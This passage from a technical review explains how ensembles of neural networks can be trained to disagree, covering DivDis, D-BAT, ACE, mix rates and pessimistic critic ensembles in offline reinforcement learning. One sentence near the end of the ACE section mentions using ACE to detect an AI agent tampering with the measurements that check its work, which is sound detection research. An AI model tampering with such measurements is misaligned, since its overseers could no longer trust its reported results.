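Abe and colleagues explain the loss by the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose three networks all correctly give "cow" a probability of 0.99. They can differ substantially only if at least one gives the right answer a lower probability. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.86 and the log loss rises from 0.01 to 0.15. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but here no member can go above 1 to offset the 0.60.

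This would not matter if the term changed only predictions that were going to be wrong, but then it would have to detect errors in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test pictures on which encouraging members to differ had produced the most spread. Large networks are confident and correct on most pictures, so changing their predictions is more likely to make them worse. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so their predictions have more room to improve. In support of this account, large ensembles that predict numbers could benefit from encouragement to differ, and the harm to classifiers was smaller when their training loss discouraged extreme confidence.

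Combining networks of different designs can also add variety, without a special loss term. Abe and colleagues tested this by forming more than 1,000 ensembles of four from a pool of 304 separately trained networks. When the members were equally good, mixing designs helped slightly. Choosing stronger members helped far more, even though strong networks made nearly identical predictions. Members of the best ensembles differed very little in their predictions, even on shifted data such as distorted ImageNet pictures. In contrast, the best random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the most diverse one.

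The identity explains how both can happen. The ensemble improves if better members reduce the mean loss by more than the spread shrinks. Suppose one ensemble has a mean member loss of 1.0 and a spread of 0.3, and another has a mean member loss of 0.4 and a spread of 0.05. The second has a sixth of the spread, but its ensemble loss is 0.35, compared with 0.7 for the first.

These results measure how good the averaged prediction is. None of the test sets was built to show whether strong classifiers agree because they share a spurious rule.

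### Asking for difference away from the labels

The losses so far reward spread on the training inputs, where the labels already say what the answer should be. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, instead reward it across all possible inputs. Their method, MOD, was a response to what they call uncertainty collapse, where the few members of a small ensemble happen to agree in a region with no training data. The loss is

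$$\text{mean member loss on the data} - \gamma \times \text{average spread on random inputs}$$

At each training step, MOD draws random inputs uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs. The draw is uniform because the developer does not know where future inputs will come from, and any other distribution would give some region less weight. These inputs need no labels, because the second term only compares the members with one another. The developer sets $\gamma$ to the largest value that does not worsen predictions on held-out source data.

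Jain and colleagues tested MOD on 38 datasets about how strongly proteins bind to short DNA sequences, using four small networks and 300 training examples per dataset. They kept the strongest-binding tenth of the sequences out of training. On those sequences, the average loss fell from 0.749 for an ordinary ensemble to 0.715 with MOD, and MOD did better on 26 of the 38 datasets. The loss also fell slightly on familiar sequences. In another test, the networks estimated men's ages from photographs, and the loss on the oldest tenth, who were held out of training, fell from 1.31 to 1.13. Negative correlation learning also helped in both tests, though less (0.736 and 1.17), and so did a version of MOD that rewarded spread only on the training inputs (0.733 and 1.26).

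These gains are consistent with the results of Abe and colleagues, because they came from networks that predicted numbers, had little data, and faced extra pressure to differ mainly where the labels did not constrain them. But MOD is better suited to novelty than to ambiguity. A picture made by drawing every pixel at random is almost always static, and would essentially never show a cow on sand. The size of the disagreement far from the data also depends on $\gamma$. In a one-dimensional example, Jain and colleagues found that too large a value made the ensemble uncertain everywhere, even near its training examples.

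Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, target the rules themselves. Their method compares the members' *input gradients*, which measure how much each member's output would change if each input feature changed slightly. Suppose a picture has one feature for the animal and one for the background. A pure background classifier might have the gradient $(0, 1)$ and a pure animal classifier $(1, 0)$. Multiplying these entry by entry and summing gives 0, while two background classifiers would give 1. The loss adds this product for every pair of members at every training example:

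$$\sum_i \text{loss}_i + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ contains the features of example $k$, $g_i$ is member $i$'s output for its top class, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The members can all give the correct answer at a training example while relying on different features, and their answers then diverge as the input moves away from that example. So this penalty, unlike a direct reward for spread, does not require the members to become less confident on the training images.

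To test it, Teney and colleagues built collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, an item of clothing, a house number, and an object or animal. In the training data, each of the four was enough to predict the label. In each test set, only one was informative. They trained 32 networks without the penalty, repeated this five times, and also tried popular methods for improving generalization. Every network relied on the digit alone and did no better than chance on the other three test sets. Plain ensembles risk this kind of shared error, and here it occurred even though three other rules fit the training data. With the penalty, networks learned patterns that ordinary training had ignored.

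Teney and colleagues also report improvements in recognizing activities in biased photographs and recognizing objects across different visual styles. But they train a collection of models in order to select one, and they stress that they don't aim to build an ensemble. Selecting a model takes information that the training data lack, such as a few labeled examples from the new setting. Part of their evidence is the accuracy of the best model in each collection, chosen using the test results. This shows that the collection contained a good model, but not that anyone could have found it without labels.

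*DIBS* (Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2021) reports that encouraging differences does directly improve an ensemble of large networks. It trains several output networks on top of a shared one and pushes their internal representations apart, and it reports relative gains of over 10% in accuracy and over 5% in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because they tested only training terms that act on predictions. The advantage of DIBS was greatest when labels were scarce. This fits Abe and colleagues' explanation, since a network trained on few labels makes fewer correct predictions that encouraging differences could spoil.

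### Accuracy and ambiguity call for different members

Whether an ensemble is good depends on whether the developer wants accuracy or a warning about ambiguity. In the example of the cow on sand, one member relies on the animal and gives "cow" a probability of 0.99, while another relies on the background and gives it 0.01. Their average is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69, far worse than the 0.01 that the first member would get alone. A developer who wants only accuracy should therefore remove the second member. But without it, the developer would get no warning that the training data left the answer open. A member that makes the average worse is therefore worth keeping for detecting ambiguity, provided that the developer uses the disagreement to ask for a label and does not simply average the answers.

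Krogh and Vedelsby's identity also suggests which inputs the members should be trained to disagree on. If members disagree on a correctly labeled training input, at least one of them is wrong, so rewarding disagreement on such inputs rewards error. Uniformly random inputs avoid this problem but rarely separate realistic rules. Unlabeled target data can include inputs that do, such as the cow on sand, and methods such as DivDis (from Lee and colleagues' *Diversify and Disambiguate*), D-BAT and ACE train their members to disagree on this data.

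## How can an ensemble find the different rules that fit ambiguous data?

In DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, the developer trains several members to label the source data correctly while giving different answers on unlabeled target data. Ideally, one member learns to classify the animal and another the background. The developer then uses a little extra information, such as the label of one cow on sand, to choose between them.

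Lee and colleagues give a formal definition of the rules that such an ensemble should cover. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the family of candidate rules and $L_S(f)$ the expected loss of rule $f$ on the source distribution. The near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L_S(f) \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. In the strict cow example, the animal rule and the background rule both have zero loss, so both belong to the set however small $\varepsilon$ is.

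For a neural network this set is far too large to search, and many of its rules differ only on pictures that nobody will ever take. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two rules as the same if they give the same answers on every target picture $x_1, \dots, x_n$. With two labels, this leaves at most $2^n$ distinct rules, which for a hundred pictures is still far more than any ensemble could hold. The target data show which differences between rules matter, but training still has to find the few useful rules.

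### Rewarding disagreement on target data

The members of DivDis are *heads*, separate final layers on top of one shared network. Rewarding heads only for giving different answers would be risky, because a head could give the opposite answer to a background classifier on every target picture and still use only the background.

DivDis instead trains the heads to give statistically independent answers, so that knowing one head's answer does not help to predict the other's. It does this by minimizing their mutual information on the target data:

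$$I(f_i,f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\log_2\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

Here $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of target pictures that head $i$ labels $a$ and head $j$ labels $b$, and $p_i(a)$ is the share that head $i$ labels $a$. (In training, these shares are averages of the heads' predicted probabilities.)

Suppose the target data contain 25 pictures each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. An animal head and a background head give each of the four possible pairs of answers 25 times, so their mutual information is zero. Two identical background heads have a mutual information of 1 bit, and so do a background head and its opposite, because in both cases one head's answer determines the other's.

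A head that answered "cow" to every target picture would also have zero mutual information with any other head. To prevent this, DivDis includes a term that compares each head's label shares $p_i$ with shares $p_0$ chosen by the developer, often those of the source data. The full loss is

$$\sum_i L_S(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two added terms. A training step costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch of target pictures as well as a batch of source pictures.

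Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, take a more direct approach with D-BAT. Its members are complete networks, trained one after another. The developer trains $f_1$ in the usual way and freezes it. For two labels, 0 and 1, the next network $f_2$ then minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{source}} \ell(f_2(x),y) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{\text{target}} \log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

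Here $p_i(y)$ is the probability that $f_i$ gives to label $y$ for the target picture. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn independently from each prediction. If both networks give "camel" a probability of 0.99, the labels differ with a probability of about 0.02, and the penalty is 3.92. If $f_2$ instead gives "camel" a probability of 0.01, the penalty falls to 0.02.

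A worst-case argument supports this loss. Suppose some rule is correct on both the source and the target data. That rule must be one of those that fit the source data. The error rate of $f_1$ on the target data is how often $f_1$ disagrees with the correct rule, so it cannot exceed the disagreement between $f_1$ and the fitting rule that differs from it most on the target data. D-BAT trains $f_2$ to approximate that most different rule. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity gives a lower bound on the members' error without any labels, and this argument gives an approximate upper bound on the error of $f_1$. The upper bound may be of little use for a flexible network, which may be able to fit the source data and contradict $f_1$ almost everywhere else.

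Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train both networks together, but found this unstable. They prove that D-BAT finds a new feature in a simplified setting where two binary features predict the label equally well and $f_1$ uses only one of them. The best $f_2$ then uses only the other, provided the unlabeled data contain inputs where the two features predict different labels.

### Choosing a member

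Once the members differ, a few labels can be enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues rank the target pictures by the total difference between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$. They ask a person to label the highest-ranked pictures, and then they keep the head that gets the most of them right.

Labeling randomly chosen pictures also works, and people can do it before training, but it takes more labels. If two rules differ on one target picture in ten, a random label has only a 10% chance of helping to choose between them. The developer would need 22 random labels for a 90% chance of getting even one useful picture. But when two confident heads give different answers to a yes/no question about a picture, a correct label for that picture always shows which head is wrong.

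A person can also choose between heads without target labels. Heat maps can show which part of a source picture each head relies on, and the person can reject the head that relies on the background. This works only if the person knows which feature should matter and the two features occupy different parts of the picture.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a collection of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the original training set, 240 of the 4,795 pictures show a bird on a mismatched background. They removed these pictures so that the background always matched the bird, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

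| Method (two members each) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, with a member chosen using labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis, with a head chosen using labels | 82.4% |

Selection barely helped the plain ensemble, presumably because neither member was a good bird classifier. The gain came from training on target pictures, where birds and backgrounds appear in all combinations. DivDis used its default of 16 labels here. In a separate test, DivDis with four labeled target pictures did better than two methods trained directly on 128 labeled ones.

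The DivDis experiments also used pictures that place a handwritten 0 or 1 next to a car or truck. In the source data, 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a truck. A model trained the ordinary way learned the digits and did no better than chance at recognizing vehicles when the pairing no longer held. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy, and one label was enough to identify the better head. Pagliardini and colleagues got 73.3% with D-BAT on a similar task.

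The gains were less consistent on data with weaker or less obvious shortcuts. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% on Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. It barely changed a single model's accuracy on Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in different visual styles (51.1% against 50.4%).

A developer can also keep all the members and use their disagreement as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four on half of the CIFAR-10 classes, using the other half as unlabeled data, then tested them on pictures from a different collection. Ordinary deep ensembles classified many of these unfamiliar pictures with over 90% confidence, whereas D-BAT's confidence was mostly below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes fell from 92% to 91.2%. The experiment tested novelty detection, so it shows that training on unlabeled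 pictures can reduce false confidence, but not that the members found rules a person would recognize.

### How often should the members disagree?

DivDis and D-BAT both make an assumption about the share of target inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this share the *mix rate*, $r$, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. If one target picture in ten shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the mix rate of the animal and background rules is 0.1.

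Suppose that each rule answers "cow" for half of the target pictures, and that cows on sand are as common as camels on grass. The rules both answer "cow" on a share $(1-r)/2$ of the pictures and both answer "camel" on another $(1-r)/2$. Each of the two possible conflicts has a share of $r/2$. If the answers were independent, each of the four pairs would have a share of 1/4, so the mutual information is

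$$I = (1-r)\log_2 2(1-r) + r\log_2 2r = 1 - H(r)$$

where $H(r)$ is the binary entropy, meaning the entropy of a yes/no answer with probabilities $r$ and $1-r$. At $r = 0.5$ the mutual information is zero, so DivDis does not penalize the correct pair of rules. At $r = 0.1$ it is 0.53 bits. DivDis would then prefer a pair of heads that disagreed on half of the pictures, although the correct rules differ on only a tenth. For 1,000 target pictures, the heads would have to disagree on about 400 ordinary ones.

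The mix rate that suits DivDis depends on how common the labels are. If both rules answer "cow" 90% of the time and their answers are independent, they would differ on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%, of pictures, so the favorable mix rate would be 0.18.

D-BAT penalizes agreement on every target picture, so its loss favors the correct pair only when $r = 1$. Any ordinary picture of a cow on grass in the unlabeled data pushes $f_2$ toward the label "camel". Developers can limit this by making $\alpha$ small, so that the loss on the source labels outweighs the penalty for agreement.

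Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that it matters how often the rules agree. They call this rate the "spurious ratio", which is one minus the mix rate. In a simple example, they label only the points in the top-left and bottom-right quarters of a square. A vertical line and a horizontal line both separate these labels. The vertical line is the correct rule, but the existing ensemble member has learned the horizontal one.

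At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT found the vertical line, while a version of DivDis that trains its members one after another found a diagonal between the vertical and horizontal lines. At a mix rate of 0.5, this version of DivDis found the vertical line, and D-BAT found the horizontal line with its answers reversed, which gets every labeled point wrong.

The same pattern appeared on the pictures of digits and vehicles, where accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Adjusting $\alpha$ for each mix rate did not fix this. The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognize hair color and the spurious feature was gender. When the mix rate went from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while DivDis's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. But the test on faces included no mix rates between 0 and 0.5, the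 range that would include data with an occasional cow on sand.

### Disagreeing on only some inputs

ACE addresses this problem by training the heads to disagree only on the inputs where they already disagree most. The developer sets a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate. With two heads and $N$ target inputs, ACE scores every input by $p_1(0)\,p_2(1)$, the probability that $f_1$ answers 0 and $f_2$ answers 1. It selects the top $k = N\bar r/2$ inputs, rounded down, as the set $T_{01}$. It selects a set $T_{10}$ in the same way for the opposite pair of answers. The target loss is

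$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[-\log p_1(0)-\log p_2(1)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1(1)-\log p_2(0)\big]$$

ACE adds this target loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss on the source labels. In a batch of 64 target pictures with a lower bound of 0.1, each of the two sets contains three pictures. If one head favours "cow" and the other "camel" on one of these pictures, the update makes both heads more confident. The other 58 pictures do not affect the target loss in that step. ACE selects new sets for the next batch. Daniels and colleagues start the bound at zero and raise it gradually during training. When one kind of conflict is much rarer than the other, they select the strongest conflicts of either kind from a single list.

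The table shows what each loss would be if the heads had learned the correct pair of rules, again with balanced labels. The mutual information is calculated for heads that are certain of their answers. The other columns are calculated for heads that each give their answer a probability of 0.99, because D-BAT's loss is infinite when two members agree with certainty. The scales differ, so values are comparable only within a column.

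| Mix rate | DivDis (bits) | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

ACE's loss stays close to its minimum when the true mix rate is at least the bound. If the bound exceeds the true rate, ACE also selects ordinary pictures and trains the heads to disagree on them.

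Training may not find the correct pair even if that pair has a low loss, because other pairs may have an equally low loss. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that plain training on the source labels also gives the correct rules the lowest possible loss. A low bound is safer in one respect but requires less disagreement, so it rules out fewer wrong pairs.

The experiments fit this account. They compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1, and scored the two heads on how well they learned both the intended rule and the spurious one. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly at lower ones. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.

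ACE's developers ran this comparison, and some of their choices may have favored ACE. They tuned every method by its total loss on held-out source and target data, which they describe as less suitable for DivDis and D-BAT. For D-BAT they mostly used values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3, although they note that D-BAT's developers had found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. The dependence on mix rate is well supported, since Benoit and colleagues found it independently for DivDis and D-BAT, but the size of ACE's advantage is less certain.

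Choosing the bound is also difficult when the mix rate is unknown. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay low until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise as ACE runs out of real conflicts. This method gave a very strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on more realistic ones. But it takes many training runs, and they used the true mix rates to choose the cutoff for an acceptable loss. They list sensitivity to the bound as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations.

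They also tested the original Waterbirds data, which has 240 exceptions. The background rule gets about 5% of the source labels wrong, so it falls outside the near-optimal set for small $\varepsilon$. Training both heads on bird labels therefore discourages either from becoming a pure background classifier. ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. The small lead over DivDis could be due to chance, since DivDis varied by about 8 points between runs. The other head's scores for recognizing backgrounds differed more clearly, at 90.7% for ACE and 72.9% for DivDis. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's worst-group accuracy was only 53.9%.

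D-BAT averaged only 60.2% accuracy at recognizing birds in this test. Its accuracy rose to 89.6% when the other network, $f_1$, was trained on correct background labels instead of bird labels. Daniels and colleagues think the background labels helped because they gave D-BAT a cleaner rule to disagree with. If $f_1$ has learned a mixture of bird and background, training a second network to disagree with it does not produce a pure bird classifier. ACE trains its heads together, so it does not depend on one member learning a clean rule first.

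Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to detecting when an AI agent has tampered with the measurements used to check its work. ACE beat simple baselines but not the best existing method.

### Disagreement without a useful rule

Even at a favorable mix rate, members can learn to disagree in ways unrelated to the intended rule. Suppose all the target pictures come from a new camera that leaves a faint tint. A network could classify by background and reverse its answer whenever it detects the tint. It would get every source label right and contradict a background classifier on every target picture without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails this way when telling source and target data apart is easier than learning a new feature. Daniels and colleagues also acknowledge a similar weakness in ACE, whose heads may disagree because of unrelated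 features.

Disagreement in such an ensemble is weaker evidence of ambiguity than it may seem, because the loss rewards disagreement whether or not the target data contain real conflicts. A person still has to look at the pictures on which the members differ, or label some of them, to find out whether the members have learned meaningful rules.

Benoit and colleagues prove a more general limit. For $n$ target inputs with two labels, as many as $2n-1$ rules can fit the source data, differ from one another on at least half of the target inputs, and each be right on no more than half. With four target pictures, for example, seven such rules can exist. The proof assumes a family of rules flexible enough to contain every possible labeling, which is roughly true of large networks. Diversity alone therefore cannot guarantee that any member of the ensemble is more accurate than random guessing. The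 methods work only when the network already tends to learn rules that people find meaningful.

This tendency depends on the network's design and on its *pretraining*, its earlier training on other data. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of design and pretraining on Waterbirds with complete correlation and on Office-Home. The second-best combination scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than the best. On Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 70.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled ImageNet pictures, about 49% with one pretrained without labels, and 25% with no pretraining. The best combination on Office-Home used a different type of network, called a vision transformer, and reached only 22.7% with DivDis on Waterbirds.

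The 70.5% is also well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. The results are not directly comparable, because Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of the dataset and turned off the random alterations DivDis normally makes to training pictures. The gap suggests that a result on one benchmark poorly predicts how well the method will work elsewhere.

The best network can depend on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues built a training set in which the correct rule agreed with two shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. They then made two unlabeled sets for D-BAT. In the first, the correct rule always conflicted with the simple network's shortcut and conflicted with the ResNet's shortcut half of the time. The simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet 56.7%. In the second, the two shortcuts were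 swapped, and the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. A mix rate always refers to a particular pair of rules, and for D-BAT one of them is whatever rule $f_1$ learned.

In their experiments, three, four or five members brought no meaningful improvement over two, and 64 heads made DivDis worse, apparently because training no longer made all the pairs differ. Lee and colleagues had found some benefit from more heads on the collages of four small pictures, where four different rules fit the training data. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, but on the hardest picture only from 51.5% to 53.4%, close to chance. The results are compatible, because a dataset built around two rules leaves little for a third head to learn. But the number of rules in real data is unknown, and the developer cannot assume that extra heads will learn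 any that the others missed.

ACE was developed to address the mix-rate problem, and its tests leave these other objections open. Daniels and colleagues used one pretrained design for all the realistic image datasets, so they did not test how much the choice of network matters. They also used two heads throughout. With two labels and $F$ heads, ACE has to consider $2^F-2$ patterns of disagreement, which is 2 for two heads but 30 for five. The developer would need a lower bound for each pattern, or one for all of them together, and rare patterns might have very few examples in the target data.

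## Why is uncertainty about long-run value harder to estimate?

The classifiers in DivDis, D-BAT and ACE learn from labels that people supplied, whereas a value function learns mostly from its own estimates. A wrong estimate for one state becomes a wrong training target for the state before it, so the error spreads back along the path. Disagreement between value functions therefore depends on how the developer builds their targets, as well as on what the data don't determine.

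### How errors travel back along a path

Suppose the drone follows a fixed policy $\pi$. The Bellman update, the standard training step for a value function, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target value

$$r + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

This is the earlier target with the policy's own action in place of the highest-valued one. Imagine that the policy always produces the same flight of 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, and that the value after the last step is zero. Because data and training are limited, the network's estimate at step $t$ differs from its target by a small amount $\varepsilon_t$. The total error $e_t$ at that step is this amount plus the discounted error from the next step:

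$$e_t = \varepsilon_t + \gamma e_{t+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{99}\gamma^t\varepsilon_t$$

With a discount of 0.99, an error made fifty steps into the flight still has about 60% of its size at the start. If the errors at different steps are independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, their variances add. The standard deviation at the start is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{99}0.99^{2t}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-0.99^{200}}{1-0.99^2}} \approx 6.6\sigma$$

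The growth is modest because independent errors partly cancel. If the network instead overrated every step of a flight over sand by $\sigma$, the errors would add up to $63.4\sigma$.

### One shared target or a separate one for each member

A developer who trains several value functions can give each member $i$ its own target, $r + \gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$. Each member then accumulates its own errors along the path, and the disagreement at the start is about $6.6\sigma$. The developer can instead give all members the same target, computed from their average, $r + \gamma\bar Q(s',\pi(s'))$. Errors from later steps then affect every member's target equally, so they cancel when members are compared. The members differ only in their errors in fitting the first step, and the disagreement is $\sigma$.

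In this example, the shared target equals the average of the separate targets, so the ensemble's mean prediction has the same error whether or not the members share a target. With five members, that error has a standard deviation of $6.6\sigma/\sqrt5$, or about $3\sigma$. The members with the shared target differ from each other by only about a third of that error.

The calculation assumes a fixed policy, a single path, errors that are independent across steps and across members, and no generalization from one state to another. Real networks violate all of these assumptions to some degree. A network represents neighboring states similarly, so errors along a path tend to have the same sign, which pushes the true figure from $6.6\sigma$ towards $63.4\sigma$.

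Errors that the members have in common are worse, because neither kind of target reveals them. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, give the relevant formula. If $k$ members each have an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the squared error of their average is

$$\big(1+\rho(k-1)\big)\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

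For five members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the expected squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction is $0.92\sigma^2$. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the spread is then $0.08\sigma^2$, less than a tenth of the members' average squared error.

Lindenberg and colleagues used a shared target to make learning faster and steadier, and they report both improvements on five Atari games. Each agent plays in its own copy of the game and trains towards the pooled predictions of all the agents. This pooling removes much of the disagreement between agents, which Lindenberg and colleagues did not need but which a developer would need to estimate uncertainty.

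### Overestimates and the lowest critic

So far the policy has been fixed. Improving a policy means choosing actions with high estimates, which favors actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average. This bias is always upward, so it does not cancel along the path. If it recurs at every step of the 100-step flight, it can grow to more than sixty times its size at one step.

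The standard remedy comes from TD3, an algorithm that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger published in 2018. It trains two value networks, called *critics*, and uses the lower of their estimates in a shared target:

$$r + \gamma\min_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',\pi(s'))$$

On average, the lower of two independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1 is about 0.6 below the true value, which offsets some of the upward bias.

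Some agents that learn as they act add the members' spread to each estimate, so that they explore what they are unsure about. An offline learner gets no chance to correct an overestimate, so it makes sense to subtract the spread instead. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) did this simply by increasing the number of critics from two to $N$. Its algorithm, SAC-N, uses the lowest of the $N$ critics' estimates both to compute the shared target and to train the policy.

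If the critics' estimates follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected minimum is approximately

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)s$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution and $\pi$ is the number 3.14. The minimum is therefore a penalty for disagreement, and $N$ controls its strength. The control is very coarse. Two critics subtract about 0.6 standard deviations, ten subtract about 1.5, and five hundred subtract about 3.

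An and colleagues checked that the penalty is larger for actions unlike those in the data. On recordings of a simulated running robot, ten critics' value estimates differed much more for random actions than for actions like the recorded ones. They then tested SAC-N on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The datasets contain recordings of three simulated robots controlled by policies ranging from random to expert. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert that learned by interacting with the simulator.

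| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAC (two critics) | 16.2 |
| Imitating the recorded actions | 49.9 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 |

CQL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, lowers the estimated value of actions that are not in the record, without measuring disagreement. On the medium-quality recordings of the one-legged hopper, the score rose from 0.8 with two critics to 100.3 with SAC-N, which needed 500 networks. Other datasets needed far fewer, and five or fewer were enough for recordings collected throughout training, which contain a wide variety of actions.

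The hopper needs so many critics because their estimates are too similar close to the recorded actions. Suppose two critics agree that steering at 10 degrees is worth 5. If both expect the value to rise by 1 per degree, they also agree that 12 degrees is worth 7, and the minimum applies no penalty. If one expects a rise and the other a fall, their estimates at 12 degrees are 7 and 3, and the minimum is 3. EDAC, the second algorithm in the same paper, adds a term to the loss that pushes these slopes apart:

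$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\big\langle\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla_a Q_i$ measures how critic $i$'s estimate changes as the action changes. When two critics' gradients are scaled to length 1, their dot product is 1 if they point in the same direction and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. Teney and colleagues used the same kind of product to diversify image classifiers. EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on the hopper datasets, where SAC-N needed 200 to 500.

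EDAC also outscored SAC-N, 52.1 to 9.5, on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations in which a robotic hand turns a pen. But every method scored close to zero on the datasets for hammering a nail and moving a ball.

Both algorithms are good ways to make a policy cautious, but disagreement among their critics is a doubtful measure of uncertainty. EDAC pushes the critics' slopes apart at every recorded action, with a strength the developer sets, however much data there is. Both algorithms also train all their critics on one shared target, so the disagreement at each state leaves out most of the uncertainty carried over from later states.

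### How a shared penalty can become a bonus

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that the shared target is a basic flaw in such methods. It compares two ways to produce a cautious estimate, the ensemble's mean minus one standard deviation. With separate targets, the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only after training. With a shared pessimistic target, the algorithm also subtracts the standard deviation from the target at every training step.

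The 100-step flight shows how different the results can be:

| Target | Disagreement at the start | Total penalty at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each member | $6.6\sigma$ | $6.6\sigma$ |
| Shared mean | $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ |
| Shared mean minus one standard deviation | $\sigma$ | $63.4\sigma$ |

The shared pessimistic target subtracts $\sigma$ at each step, and these penalties add up without cancelling, as if the errors all had the same sign. In this example, that makes the target far too low.

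With a real network, the mistake can also go in the other direction. In the example, changing the estimate in one state had no effect on any other, but networks generalize. Suppose that each unit subtracted from the target in state B raises the network's estimate in state A by 0.8, and that the members disagree by 3 in state B and by 1 in state A. Subtracting 3 in B raises the estimate in A by 2.4, while A's own penalty lowers it by only 1. The estimate for A, which was meant to be cautious, ends up 1.4 above the plain average. Separate targets avoid this because the standard deviation is subtracted last and cannot be negative, so the result cannot exceed the average.

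Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that the two penalties have these forms for infinitely wide networks, an idealization that makes the mathematics of training tractable. They then ran 1,000 simulations with linear models on small random datasets. In 221 of them, the shared target gave an optimistic estimate for at least one state and action. The simulations were not meant to resemble a real task, so this result shows that the problem is easy to produce but does not measure how often it occurs in practice.

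Their own algorithm, MSG, trains every critic on its own target. The policy then maximizes

$$\text{mean}_i\,Q_i(s,a) + \beta\,\text{std}_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

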